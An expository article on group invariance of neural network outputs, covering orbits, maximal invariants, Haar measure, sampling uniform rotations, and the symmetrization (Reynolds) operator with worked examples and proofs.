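# Group invariance of neural network outputs: orbits, Haar averaging and the symmetrization operator

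## What does it mean for a network's output to be invariant under a group?

A function is invariant under a group of transformations if applying any of them to the input leaves the output unchanged. The area of a triangle does not depend on which way the triangle points, and the sum of a list of numbers does not depend on their order. Many neural network tasks are also invariant, at least roughly. For example, a rotated molecule has the same energy, and a slightly shifted picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. An ordinary network does not have this invariance built in. It receives a molecule as an array of coordinates, and rotating the molecule produces a different array. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) points out that such a network has to learn the same physical pattern again for many orientations.

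One general way to make a network's output invariant is to average it over all transformed versions of the input. The symmetrization operator, or Reynolds operator, maps a function to this average. Defining it precisely requires some group theory.

### Networks, training and test error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Blum-Smith and Villar (2022), in *Machine learning and invariant theory*, write the classical kind, the multilayer perceptron, as F(x) = ρ∘L_T∘…∘ρ∘L_1(x), where each L_i(x) = A_i x + b_i is an affine map and ρ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The parameters are the entries of the A_i and b_i, and the architecture is the family of functions obtained by varying them.

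Training begins with examples (x_i, y_i), such as images with their labels. An optimization procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs f(x_i) are from the labels y_i.

Test error is the average loss on examples not used in training. The inputs come from a distribution μ, and the target f* is the function that gives the right answer. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so several functions in the family can fit the training data perfectly and still disagree on new inputs. If f* is known to be invariant, any candidate that is not invariant must be wrong on some input.

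### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set G with a rule for composing its elements that meets four conditions. Composing two elements of G gives an element of G; composition is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc); there is an identity e with ea = ae = a for every a; and every a has an inverse a⁻¹ in G with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. For example, the rotations of space about a fixed point form a group, since performing one rotation after another gives a rotation and every rotation can be undone by another rotation.

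An action of G on a set X of inputs is a rule that sends each element g and each input x to an input gx, in such a way that ex = x and g(hx) = (gh)x. Four actions will serve as examples:

- Sign flips: the group {+1, −1} multiplies a real number.
- Cyclic shifts: a group of n elements moves the coordinates of a vector along by 0, 1, …, n−1 places, and whatever falls off the end returns at the front.
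- Permutations: the symmetric group S_n, with n! elements, reorders a list of n points. A computer has to store a set as a list, and this action expresses that the order of storage means nothing.
- Rotations: the group SO(3), the 3×3 matrices R with RᵀR = I and determinant 1, turns all the points of a cloud together about the origin. This group is infinite.

The orbit of x is the set Gx = {gx : g in G} of all points that elements of G map x to. The stabilizer of x is the set {g in G : gx = x} of transformations that leave x unchanged. The quotient X/G is the set of all orbits.

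| Action | Orbit of an input | Stabilizer | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips of a number | {x, −x}, or {0} alone | The identity; the whole group at 0 | The numbers x ≥ 0 |
| Cyclic shifts of a vector | Its n shifts, or fewer if it has a repeating pattern | Shifts by a whole number of repeats | Arrangements of n numbers around a circle |
| Permutations of n points | All orderings of the list | Permutations that exchange only coinciding points | Unordered collections of n points |
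| Rotations of a point cloud | The cloud in every orientation | The identity, unless all points lie on one line through the origin | Clouds up to orientation |

For a finite group, the size of an input's orbit times the size of its stabilizer equals the size of the group. For example, the list (1,1,2) has three orderings under S_3, and two permutations leave it unchanged, the identity and the swap of the two 1s. The product is 3 × 2 = 6, the size of S_3.

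Two orbits are either equal or disjoint. If the orbits of x and y share a point, then gx = hy for some g and h in the group, so y = h⁻¹gx lies in the orbit of x. The orbit of x therefore contains the orbit of y, and by the same argument the orbit of y contains the orbit of x, so the two are equal. Every x lies in its own orbit because ex = x, so the orbits partition X.

### The vectors (3,1,2) and (2,1,3)

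Take vectors with three coordinates and let the cyclic shifts act. Moving each coordinate one place to the right gives

(3,1,2) → (2,3,1) → (1,2,3) → (3,1,2),

an orbit of three points. Starting from the other vector gives

(2,1,3) → (3,2,1) → (1,3,2) → (2,1,3),

again three points, and none of them occurs in the first list. Reading to the right and around the end shows why: in (3,1,2) a 2 follows the 1, in (2,1,3) a 3 follows it, and no shift alters what follows what.

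When all six permutations act, the two orbits merge into one orbit of six points, because swapping the outer coordinates turns (3,1,2) into (2,1,3).

The choice of group determines which inputs an invariant function can distinguish. The polynomial p(x) = x₁x₂² + x₂x₃² + x₃x₁² is invariant under cyclic shifts, because a shift only reorders its terms. It equals 25 at (3,1,2) and its shifts, and 23 at (2,1,3) and its shifts. A function invariant under all permutations must take the same value at all of these vectors. A larger group has larger orbits and leaves fewer invariant functions, which helps if the target has the larger symmetry and hurts otherwise.

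### Invariant and equivariant functions

A function f on X is invariant under G if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G and every x in X. It is equivariant if f(gx) = ψ(g)f(x), where ψ(g) describes how g transforms outputs. Invariance is the special case in which ψ(g) leaves every output unchanged. Lippmann and Hamprecht illustrate equivariance with Newton's second law. The acceleration of a body is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass, so rotating all the forces rotates the acceleration with them. The length of the acceleration vector does not change, so it is invariant.

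Ordinary network layers are seldom equivariant under rotations. A common choice for the activation function ρ is ReLU, which replaces negative coordinates with zero. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of the point (1,1) and a half turn of the plane. Turning first gives (−1,−1), which ReLU sends to (0,0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1,1) unchanged, and the half turn then sends it to (−1,−1).

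Equivariant layers followed by an invariant last step make an invariant network, because if u(gx) = ψ(g)u(x) and v(ψ(g)z) = v(z), then v(u(gx)) = v(u(x)). Equivariance can severely restrict a layer. For permutations of n numbers, the only equivariant linear layers compute θ₀xᵢ + θ₁(x₁ + … + xₙ) at position i, as *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) recounts, so they have two weights instead of the n² in an unrestricted linear layer.

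Invariance has a description that mentions only orbits. For any function f on X the following three statements are equivalent.

(a) f is invariant.
(b) f is constant on each orbit.
(c) f(x) = h(Gx) for some function h on the quotient X/G.

Any two points of one orbit can be written as x and gx, so (a) implies that f takes the same value at both, which is (b). Given (b), we define h on each orbit as the value f takes there. This is well defined because f is constant on the orbit, and (c) follows. Since x and gx have the same orbit, (c) gives f(gx) = h(G(gx)) = h(Gx) = f(x), which is (a).

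*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) illustrates invariance with rotations of the plane about the origin. The orbits are circles, so an invariant function of the polar coordinates (r, θ) depends only on r.

### Maximal invariants

An orbit is awkward to represent on a computer, so it is more convenient to use a label for it. A maximal invariant is an invariant function M that takes different values on different orbits, so M(x) = M(y) only if y = gx for some g. Bloem-Reddy and Teh say that it acts as an index of the orbits. By the same argument, statement (c) holds with M(x) in place of Gx, so every invariant function is a function of M.

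Sorting is a maximal invariant for permutations of a list of numbers, since two lists have the same sorted version exactly when one is a reordering of the other. The sum is invariant but not maximal, because (3,1,2) and (2,2,2) both add up to 6. For the group of all rotations and reflections of n-dimensional space, *Maximal invariant*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the sum of squares x₁² + … + xₙ², which is the squared length of the vector. Sorting is not maximal for cyclic shifts, because it sends both (3,1,2) and (2,1,3) to (1,2,3), although neither is a cyclic shift of the other. Mapping each vector to the one in its orbit that comes first in dictionary order is maximal, and it sends these two vectors to (1,2,3) and (1,3,2).

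For a cloud of several points, the length of each point is not enough because it doesn't determine the angles between them. Blum-Smith and Villar state the classical result that a function of the vectors v₁, …, vₙ is invariant under rotations and reflections if and only if it is a function of the inner products vᵢᵀvⱼ. Under rotations alone, these products are still invariant but no longer maximal, because a left-handed molecule and its mirror image have identical inner products even though no rotation carries one onto the other.

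Machine-learning researchers usually speak of separating invariants, which together distinguish all orbits. *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning* (2022) shows that for inputs of dimension D, if a suitable continuous family of separating invariants is available, 2D + 1 members chosen at random are enough to separate all orbits. Feeding these invariants into a network that can approximate arbitrary functions yields an architecture that can approximate arbitrary invariant functions, as *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) explains. Most invariant networks in use instead stack equivariant layers, and for them separation alone guarantees less. The same paper cites three architectures that all separate the orbits of S_n on lists of n numbers but, for n ≥ 3, can approximate three different families of functions, each strictly larger than the one before.

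### Target, data and network

The input distribution μ can also be invariant, meaning that if X has distribution μ, then so does gX for every g in the group. Loosely, x and gx are equally likely. The standard normal distribution on the plane is invariant under rotations. The uniform distribution on the three vectors (3,1,2), (2,3,1) and (1,2,3) is invariant under cyclic shifts but not under all permutations, since it assigns the other three orderings probability zero.

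Saying that a learning problem "has rotation symmetry" may mean that the target is invariant, f*(gx) = f*(x), that the data distribution μ is invariant, or that the trained network is invariant. None of these implies another. Theoretical work often assumes the first two together. For instance, *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) counts the label as part of the data point and assumes that transforming the data point leaves its distribution exactly or approximately unchanged.

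In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) distinguish invariance of the target from invariance of the data distribution. Baseballs appear in photographs in any orientation, whereas coffee mugs mostly stand upright with the handle at the side. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so the target is invariant even though the data distribution is not. To measure how far the data distribution μ is from invariant, they apply random group elements to half of a dataset and train a classifier to predict which examples were transformed. If μ is invariant, no classifier can do better than 50 percent accuracy.

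Their formula for finite groups gives a best possible accuracy of 1 − m/(2r) when the data spread evenly over m of the r points in an orbit. In the small example above, data that contain only the sorted vector (1,2,3), out of six orderings, give 11/12. Data spread evenly over the three cyclic shifts of (3,1,2) give 3/4 when tested for permutation invariance. On real data, Lawrence and colleagues found strong departures from rotation invariance in every point-cloud benchmark they list, including QM9's molecules and ModelNet40's household shapes. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests*, treat the same question as a formal statistical test of whether a distribution is invariant under a compact group. Compact groups include every finite group and the rotations.

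The handwritten digits 6 and 9 are harder to classify. Lawrence and colleagues regard them as distinct digits that merely look alike after a half turn, so they attribute the asymmetry to the data. They point out that classifiers tell the two apart with high accuracy in practice. But if a half turn makes an image of a 6 identical, pixel for pixel, to an image of a 9, the target is not invariant, and a network that ignores orientation must get one of the two wrong.

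Unless its construction guarantees invariance, a trained network has to be tested for it. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on transformed copies of point clouds. They compared the class probabilities it assigned to x and to gx using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. One dataset has five classes that differ in topology, for example in the number of holes, so its labels are exactly invariant under every transformation in the study. The network came close to invariance under rotations, shifts and rescalings after only a few transformed copies per example. Under general linear maps, which distort angles, it remained further from invariance and less accurate even with many copies, although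 the labels are just as invariant under these maps.

### Ways of making a network invariant

*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) lists more than six techniques for building symmetry into learning, but most of the literature relies on four ideas.

An invariant architecture satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for all parameter values. Deep Sets (Zaheer and colleagues, discussed by Bloem-Reddy and Teh) applies one function φ to every element of a set, adds the results and applies another function to the sum, so the order of the elements doesn't affect the output. Such an architecture guarantees invariance only under the group the designer chose, which for Deep Sets is the group of permutations. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a Deep Sets model on point clouds with small shifts and tested it on point clouds with larger shifts, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

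Data augmentation changes the training, not the architecture. In the usual procedure, which Chen and colleagues describe, each training step draws a random group element g for each example x it uses and trains the network on gx with the label of x. The resulting invariance is approximate, but the method works with any network. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, relies on data augmentation, although AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in.

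Canonicalization replaces each input by one chosen representative of its orbit, as when one sorts a list before the network receives it.

Averaging replaces f(x), for any function f, with the mean of f(gx) over all g in the group. Averaging f(x) = x₁x₂² over the three cyclic shifts gives one third of the polynomial p above, so the result is 25/3 at (3,1,2) and 23/3 at (2,1,3). Averaging over all six permutations gives 8 at both points. For a finite group, the mean uses a sum with one term per group element. There are infinitely many rotations, so for them the sum becomes an integral against Haar measure, the uniform distribution on the group.

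## How can one average over a group with infinitely many elements?

For a finite group with |G| elements, the average (1/|G|) Σ f(gx) is invariant because all its terms have the same weight. Replacing x with hx changes each term f(gx) to f(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh does too, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. With unequal weights, the reordering would usually change the result.

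An average over rotations needs a different definition, because equal positive weights on infinitely many elements would add up to infinity. The same problem arises when one picks a random point on a line segment. It is solved there by giving probabilities to sets of points, and "uniform" means that intervals of equal length have equal probability. Sets of rotations have no obvious equivalent of length, because it takes three numbers to describe a rotation in space, and different ways of choosing these numbers lead to different notions of size. But sets of rotations can be compared using the group's own operation, composition. Two sets should have the same probability if composing every rotation in the first with one fixed rotation gives the second.

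### Haar measure

Haar measure on a compact group G is the probability distribution λ with λ(G) = 1 and

λ(gA) = λ(Ag) = λ(A)

for every g in G and every measurable set A of group elements, where gA = {ga : a in A} and Ag = {ag : a in A}. For a group of matrices, compact means closed and bounded. SO(3) is bounded because the columns of a rotation matrix have length 1, so no entry is larger than 1 in absolute value. It is closed because a limit of matrices with RᵀR = I and determinant 1 has the same two properties.

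In terms of integrals, the condition is that for every continuous function φ on G and every fixed h,

∫ φ(hg) dλ(g) = ∫ φ(gh) dλ(g) = ∫ φ(g) dλ(g).

The group average is now (Sf)(x) = ∫ f(gx) dλ(g), where λ is the Haar probability measure. The right invariance of λ replaces the reordering of the sum and gives (Sf)(hx) = ∫ f(ghx) dλ(g) = (Sf)(x). On a finite group, λ must give every element the same mass, 1/|G|, so the integral is the old average. *Structure-preserving GANs* (Birrell, Rey-Bellet and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition for neural networks.

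Every compact group has a Haar measure. *Lineage of the Theory of Invariant Integrals on Groups* (Hirai, 2022) recounts a proof that John von Neumann published in 1935. The proof averages finitely many translates φ(ga₁), …, φ(gaₙ) of a continuous function φ on the group. With suitable a₁, …, aₙ, this average comes as close as one likes to a constant, which is the integral of φ. For example, for plane rotations through an angle θ, cos²θ varies between 0 and 1, but the mean of cos²θ, cos²(θ + 120°) and cos²(θ + 240°) is 1/2 for every θ. The infinite average is thus a limit of finite ones. *Invariant measure and equidistribution in compact groups* (2020) describes von Neumann's construction as a limit of measures, each supported on finitely many points.

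There is only one Haar measure, and a double integral shows why. Let λ be a probability measure on G that is invariant on the left, λ(gA) = λ(A), and let ν be one that is invariant on the right, ν(Ag) = ν(A). For a continuous function φ, consider

∬ φ(gh) dν(g) dλ(h).

The double integral of φ(gh) with respect to λ in h and ν in g can be computed in either order, because φ is bounded and both measures are finite. For fixed g, left invariance of λ gives ∫ φ(gh) dλ(h) = ∫ φ dλ. This does not depend on g, and ν has total mass 1, so integrating over h first gives ∫ φ dλ. For fixed h, right invariance of ν gives ∫ φ(gh) dν(g) = ∫ φ dν, so integrating over g first gives ∫ φ dν. Hence ∫ φ dλ = ∫ φ dν for every continuous φ, and λ = ν.

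Every left-invariant probability measure therefore equals every right-invariant one. Both kinds exist, because if λ is left-invariant, then giving each set A the mass λ(A⁻¹) defines a right-invariant measure, where A⁻¹ is the set of inverses of the elements of A. So there is exactly one invariant probability measure λ, which is invariant on both sides and satisfies λ(A⁻¹) = λ(A). The argument needs finite total mass. On some non-compact groups, such as the maps x → ax + b with a > 0, the left-invariant and right-invariant measures differ even after rescaling.

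### Uniform rotations of the plane and of space

A rotation of the plane has one angle θ. Composing it with a rotation through α adds α to θ, which moves every arc of angles around the circle without changing its length. Haar measure therefore has the constant density 1/(2π), and

(Sf)(x) = (1/2π) ∫ f(R_θ x) dθ, with θ from 0 to 2π,

where R_θ is the rotation through θ. For f(x) = x₁² this gives (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

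In space, every rotation is a turn about the z-axis through an angle γ, followed by a turn about the x-axis through β and another turn about the z-axis through α. These are Euler angles, with α and γ between 0 and 2π and β between 0 and π. It is tempting to draw all three uniformly, but the resulting rotations are not uniform. The angle β measures how far the rotation moves the north pole (0,0,1). A uniform rotation must send the pole to a uniformly distributed point of the sphere, and there is little area near the pole: the circle of points at angle β from it has length 2π sin β. Haar measure accordingly has the density

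sin β / (8π²)

with respect to dα dβ dγ. Diaconis and Forrester (2015), in *A. Hurwitz and the origins of random matrix theory in mathematics*, prove the formula for n dimensions, where a rotation has n(n−1)/2 Euler angles and the density is a constant times a product of powers of their sines. Since the density is a product, the angles are independent.

Leaving out the factor sin β causes a large error. With β uniform, the pole lands within 30 degrees of its starting point with probability 1/6, whereas the correct probability is (1 − cos 30°)/2, or about 0.067. Worse, the average is no longer invariant. For example, with uniform Euler angles, the average of the squared height f(x) = x₃² is 1/2 starting from (0,0,1) but 1/4 starting from (1,0,0), although the two points lie on the same orbit. Under Haar measure both averages are 1/3. To correct the error, one can draw α and γ uniformly and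 draw cos β, instead of β, uniformly between −1 and 1.

### Drawing a uniform rotation on a computer

Euler angles become cumbersome in higher dimensions. The usual recipe starts from a random matrix:

1. Fill an n×n matrix Z with independent draws from the standard normal distribution.
2. Factor it as Z = QR, where Q is orthogonal (QᵀQ = I) and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
3. Multiply column j of Q by the sign of the diagonal entry R_jj.
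4. If the determinant of the result is −1, change the sign of its first column.

The first three steps give a Haar-distributed element of O(n), the group of all rotations and reflections, and the fourth turns it into a Haar-distributed rotation. The recipe relies on the observation that Q follows Haar measure if the diagonal of R is positive, which *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) credits to Birkhoff and Gulati.

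The reason is a symmetry of the normal distribution. The density of Z is proportional to exp(−½ Σ z_ij²), and the sum of squares is the trace of ZᵀZ. For a fixed orthogonal matrix U, (UZ)ᵀ(UZ) = ZᵀZ, and multiplication by U preserves volume, so UZ has the same distribution as Z. If Z = QR, where R has a positive diagonal, then UZ = (UQ)R. An invertible matrix has only one such factorization, so UQ is the orthogonal factor of UZ and therefore has the same distribution as Q. The distribution of Q is thus left-invariant, and by uniqueness it is Haar measure.

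Without the sign rule, Z has many factorizations, because flipping the signs of a column of Q and the matching row of R leaves the product QR unchanged. When n = 1, for example, Z is a single number, and a routine that always returns Q = 1 and R = Z gives a valid factorization in which Q is not random. Step 3 changes Q to the sign of Z, which is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each.

Standard software has this problem in larger dimensions too. *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, by Mezzadri, demonstrates it for unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones. The eigenvalues of a unitary matrix lie on the unit circle, and under Haar measure their density along the circle is constant. Mezzadri generated 10,000 matrices of size 50×50 with an uncorrected library routine, and their eigenvalue density was clearly not constant. The common packages use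 essentially the same algorithms, so switching to another would not have helped. In the complex case, the correction multiplies column j by R_jj/|R_jj| instead of a sign. *Software compensation of trigger-synchronous control-frame errors in qubits and qudits* (2026) applies this correction when generating random unitary matrices for benchmarking quantum operations.

If the rotations g₁, …, g_m are drawn uniformly at random, the mean of f(g₁x), …, f(g_m x) approximates the integral, and the error shrinks as m grows.

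### Why the group must be compact

The translations of the line, x → x + t with t any real number, have no invariant probability distribution. If there were one, the sets of translations with t in [n, n+1), for each integer n, would all have the same mass c, because they differ only by a translation. These sets don't overlap and together make up the whole group, so their masses would have to add up to 1. But infinitely many copies of c add up to 0 if c = 0 and to infinity otherwise.

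Scalings x → cx with c > 0 fail in the same way, because taking logarithms turns them into translations. Diaconis and Forrester note that the invariant measure for scalings is dc/c. This measure gives the same mass, log 2, to the factors from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8.

The Lorentz group of special relativity consists of the linear maps of space-time that preserve −t² + x₁² + x₂² + x₃². It contains rotations of space and also boosts, which relate observers in uniform relative motion. The matrix of a boost contains the entry cosh η, where η can be any real number, so the group is unbounded and therefore not compact. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, state that a locally compact group always has an invariant measure, but this measure has finite total mass only if the group is compact.

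One could average over a finite window instead, for example all shifts t between −L and L. If |f| is at most M, moving the input by h then changes the average by at most |h|M/L, so a wide window makes the result nearly invariant. But if f is zero outside some interval, the average tends to zero everywhere as L grows, so the invariant limit retains no information about f. Zhou and colleagues point out that large transformations also cause a problem for trained networks, because they move an input far outside the region that the training data covered.

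### Substitutes for the missing average

Translations form a compact group when a picture has periodic boundaries, meaning that whatever leaves on the right returns on the left, and likewise at the top and bottom. Each shift is then described by two angles, and sampling from Haar measure means drawing both uniformly. Zhou and colleagues average over such shifts for simulations of self-propelled particles and of reacting chemicals, which do have periodic boundaries. Wrapping an ordinary photograph this way would create a seam that the original scene does not have.

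A compact subgroup always has its own Haar measure, so one can average over the rotations in the Lorentz group. This gives invariance under rotations but not under boosts.

Weyl's unitary trick replaces averaging over a non-compact group with averaging over a compact one, which need not lie inside the original group. Take a finite sum f(x) = Σ c_a xᵃ with integer exponents a, possibly negative, and let the scalings x → gx with g > 0 act on x. The formula also makes sense for complex x, so one can average f(zx) over the unit circle, the compact group of complex numbers z with |z| = 1. The mean of zᵃ over the circle is 0 unless a = 0, so the average is the constant c₀, which is also invariant under the original scalings. In general, the trick works when the compact and non-compact groups both extend to the same complex group. A polynomial invariant under either group is then invariant under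 the whole complex group, and so under the other.

For the Lorentz group, the complex numbers enter through the time coordinate. Zhou and colleagues consider f(t,x) = t² with one dimension of space. Averaging over rotations and reflections of the (t,x) plane gives (t² + x²)/2, which is not invariant under boosts. If one first writes u = it, then t² = −u², and averaging over rotations and reflections of the (u,x) plane gives −(u² + x²)/2. Substituting u = it again gives (t² − x²)/2, which is invariant under boosts.

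They also apply the trick to changes of physical units, where it keeps the dimensionless terms of a formula, such as those in the Reynolds number of a fluid flow, and deletes the rest. The trick requires a function with a suitable complex extension, which polynomials have but a network with ReLU activations may not.

Frames need no invariant distribution at all, because they average over a small finite set of group elements chosen for each input.

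### From Hurwitz's integral to Haar's theorem

Adolf Hurwitz introduced the invariant integral in 1897 to determine whether all polynomial invariants of a group can be written as polynomials in finitely many of them. For finite groups, he could show that they can by averaging over the group. For rotations in n dimensions, where David Hilbert's methods had worked only up to n = 3, Hurwitz replaced the sum over the group with an integral and computed the invariant measure in Euler angles.

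According to Hirai, the first major application came 27 years later, when Issai Schur used the integral to classify how rotation groups can act linearly on vector spaces. Schur sent drafts to Hermann Weyl before publication. In his reply, published in 1924, Weyl extended the method to non-compact matrix groups by integrating over compact groups with the same complex form, which is the origin of the unitary trick.

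These integrals relied on smooth coordinates. In 1933 Alfréd Haar proved, without using derivatives, that every metrizable and separable locally compact group has an invariant measure. Von Neumann proved uniqueness for compact groups in 1935 and for locally compact groups in 1936. In 1940 André Weil extended Haar's existence result to all locally compact groups.

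## What does the symmetrization operator do to a function?

The symmetrization operator S maps a function f to its average over a compact group G with Haar measure λ,

(Sf)(x) = ∫ f(gx) dλ(g).

If g is a uniformly random element of the group, then gx is a random point on the orbit of x, and (Sf)(x) is the expected value of f at that point. The integral defining Sf exists for every bounded measurable f and, if the action is continuous, for every continuous f. S is linear because integrals are, so S(af + bh) = a·Sf + b·Sh for all numbers a and b.

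### From Haar measure to the properties of S

As explained above, right invariance of λ makes Sf invariant. Left invariance gives a companion identity. Let f_h be the function f_h(x) = f(hx), which transforms the input by h before evaluating f. Then

(Sf_h)(x) = ∫ f(hgx) dλ(g) = ∫ f(gx) dλ(g) = (Sf)(x),

so f and all its transformed versions have the same average.

The operator S leaves f unchanged exactly when f is invariant. If f is invariant, the integrand f(gx) equals f(x) for every g, so (Sf)(x) = f(x)·λ(G) = f(x), because λ(G) = 1. Conversely, if Sf = f, then f is invariant because Sf is. Since Sf is invariant, S(Sf) = Sf, so averaging a second time has no effect and the linear operator S is a projection.

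Invariant factors can be moved out of the average. If h is invariant, then h(gx) = h(x) does not depend on g, and

S(hf) = h·Sf.

*Symmetric measures via moments* compares this with the rule in probability theory that a conditional expectation treats a known quantity as a constant. S is in fact a conditional expectation when the input distribution μ is invariant.

Averaging also cannot make a function larger. If f lies between m and M on an orbit, so does its average, because λ is a probability measure. The maximum of |Sf| is therefore at most the maximum of |f|. For squares, expanding the variance of f along the orbit of x gives

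0 ≤ ∫ (f(gx) − (Sf)(x))² dλ(g) = (S(f²))(x) − ((Sf)(x))².

So the square of the average is at most the average of the square, with equality only if f is constant on the orbit, apart from a set of group elements of measure zero.

Let ‖f‖² = ∫ f(x)² dμ(x) be the mean square of f under the input distribution μ. If μ is invariant, x and gx have the same distribution, so S(f²) and f² have the same mean. Since (Sf)² ≤ S(f²) at every input, ‖Sf‖ ≤ ‖f‖. This bound can fail if μ is not invariant, because μ may put most of its weight on inputs where f is small. The bound max |Sf| ≤ max |f| holds for any μ.

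### Orthogonal decomposition

From here on, let μ be invariant and consider functions with finite mean square. Their inner product is ⟨f,h⟩ = ∫ f(x)h(x) dμ(x), and two functions are orthogonal if it is zero. The operator S is self-adjoint, meaning that ⟨Sf,h⟩ = ⟨f,Sh⟩:

⟨Sf,h⟩ = ∬ f(gx) h(x) dμ(x) dλ(g)
= ∬ f(x) h(g⁻¹x) dμ(x) dλ(g)
= ∬ f(x) h(gx) dμ(x) dλ(g) = ⟨f,Sh⟩.

The second line replaces x with g⁻¹x, which is valid because μ is invariant. The third replaces g with g⁻¹, which is valid because a set of group elements and the set of their inverses have the same Haar measure.

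Now split f into its average and the rest, f = Sf + f⊥. The non-invariant part f⊥ averages to zero, because Sf⊥ = Sf − S(Sf) = 0. It is also orthogonal to every invariant function h, since

⟨h,f⊥⟩ = ⟨Sh,f⊥⟩ = ⟨h,Sf⊥⟩ = 0.

Taking h = Sf shows that the two parts of f are orthogonal, which gives the Pythagorean identity

‖f‖² = ‖Sf‖² + ‖f⊥‖².

More generally, for any invariant h, the difference Sf − h is invariant and therefore orthogonal to f⊥, so

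‖f − h‖² = ‖Sf − h‖² + ‖f⊥‖².

The last term does not depend on h, and the first is smallest when h = Sf. So Sf is the invariant function closest to f in mean square, and it is unique up to changes on a set of inputs of probability zero. Elesedy and Zaidi prove the decomposition and this least-squares property. If h is an invariant target f*, the same identity gives the effect of averaging on the squared test error.

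For the sign flip x → −x, the decomposition is the familiar one into even and odd functions, with Sf = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 and f⊥ = (f(x) − f(−x))/2. Elesedy and Zaidi call f⊥ the anti-symmetric part for every group, but for larger groups it need not change sign under any transformation. To illustrate the decomposition, they use rotations of the plane and the function f = r cos(r − 2θ) cos(r + 2θ) in polar coordinates. A product formula for cosines gives

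f = (r/2) cos 2r + (r/2) cos 4θ.

The first term does not depend on the angle, and the second averages to zero around every circle, so they are Sf and f⊥.

We can often tell that an average is zero without computing it. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) notes that S is zero on any closed space U of functions that the group maps to itself and whose only invariant function is 0. This is because Sf is an average of functions f_g in U, so it lies in U and is invariant. For rotations of the plane, the linear functions ax₁ + bx₂ form such a space, because a half turn changes the sign of each of them and so only 0 is invariant. Every linear function on the plane therefore averages to zero.

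### Three functions on two orbits

The orbits of (3,1,2) and (2,1,3) under cyclic shifts show how much information an average can lose. The table lists the values of three functions at the points of each orbit, in the order (3,1,2), (2,3,1), (1,2,3) for the first orbit and (2,1,3), (3,2,1), (1,3,2) for the second.

| Function f | Values on the first orbit | Sf | Values on the second orbit | Sf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
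| x₁ − x₂ | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 2, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| x₁x₂² | 3, 18, 4 | 25/3 | 2, 12, 9 | 23/3 |

The average of x₁ − x₂ is zero at every input, not only at these six, because the three shifted terms cancel. Applying ReLU before averaging prevents the cancellation, so the order of the two operations matters. The average of max(0, x₁ − x₂) is 2/3 on both orbits, whereas applying ReLU to the average of x₁ − x₂ gives 0. The average of max(0, x₁ − x₂) is invariant but does not distinguish the two orbits, while the average of x₁x₂² takes a different value on each.

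The same numbers illustrate the Pythagorean identity. Let μ be uniform on the six points, which is invariant under cyclic shifts. The mean square of f = x₁x₂² is 289/3, the sum of 577/9 from the average Sf and 290/9 from f⊥, so averaging removes about a third of it. Averaging reduces the mean square of max(0, x₁ − x₂) from 1 to 4/9, and that of x₁ − x₂ to 0.

The function x₁ − x₂ averages to zero on both orbits but has a different list of values on each, and averaging a power of the function can reveal the difference. The squares average to 2 on both orbits, but the cubes average to 2 on the first and −2 on the second. In general, for a finite group G, the averages of a function's first |G| powers determine its list of values on an orbit up to order, where a value counts once for each group element producing it. If the lists on two orbits differ by more than order, at least one of these averages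 therefore differs too. The necessary power can be high. For any N > 1, *Group invariant separating polynomials on a Banach space* (2020) constructs a polynomial that separates a point from an invariant set, where the averages of its first N − 1 powers fail to separate them but the average of its Nth power succeeds.

### Invariant polynomials separate orbits

The average of a badly chosen function may take the same value on two different orbits, but if the group G is compact and acts linearly and continuously on n-dimensional space, there is always a polynomial whose average takes different values on them. To prove this, let A and B be two different orbits. They are disjoint, and each is compact because it is the image of G under the continuous map g → gx, where x is any point in the orbit.

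1. Define F(y) = d(y,B)/(d(y,A) + d(y,B)), where d is the distance from a point to a set. This function is continuous, equals 1 on A and equals 0 on B.
2. By Weierstrass's approximation theorem, some polynomial p differs from F by less than 1/3 everywhere on A and B. So p is above 2/3 on A and below 1/3 on B.
3. Average p over the group. The value of Sp on A is an average of numbers above 2/3, and its value on B is an average of numbers below 1/3. Hence Sp is invariant and takes different values on A and B.

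If p is a polynomial, so is Sp. For each fixed g, p(gx) is a polynomial in the coordinates of x with the same degree as p, and its coefficients depend continuously on g. Integrating over the group averages these coefficients. *Periodicity in the stable representation theory of crystallographic groups* (2010) outlines this proof. *Approximate Synthetic Spectra of Quantum Systems Associated with Compact Lie Groups* (2026) starts instead from the squared distance to one of the orbits, which is already invariant if the group acts by orthogonal matrices.

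A similar argument shows that invariant polynomials can approximate every continuous invariant function f on a compact set K. The set of all gx with x in K contains K and is still compact, so some polynomial p is within ε of f on this larger set. Since Sf = f, the averaged polynomial Sp satisfies |Sp − f| = |S(p − f)| ≤ ε on K. *Invariant polynomials and machine learning* (Haddadin, 2021) extends this result to complex groups that need not be compact, such as the complex form of the Lorentz group, provided that they have the same polynomial invariants as a compact subgroup.

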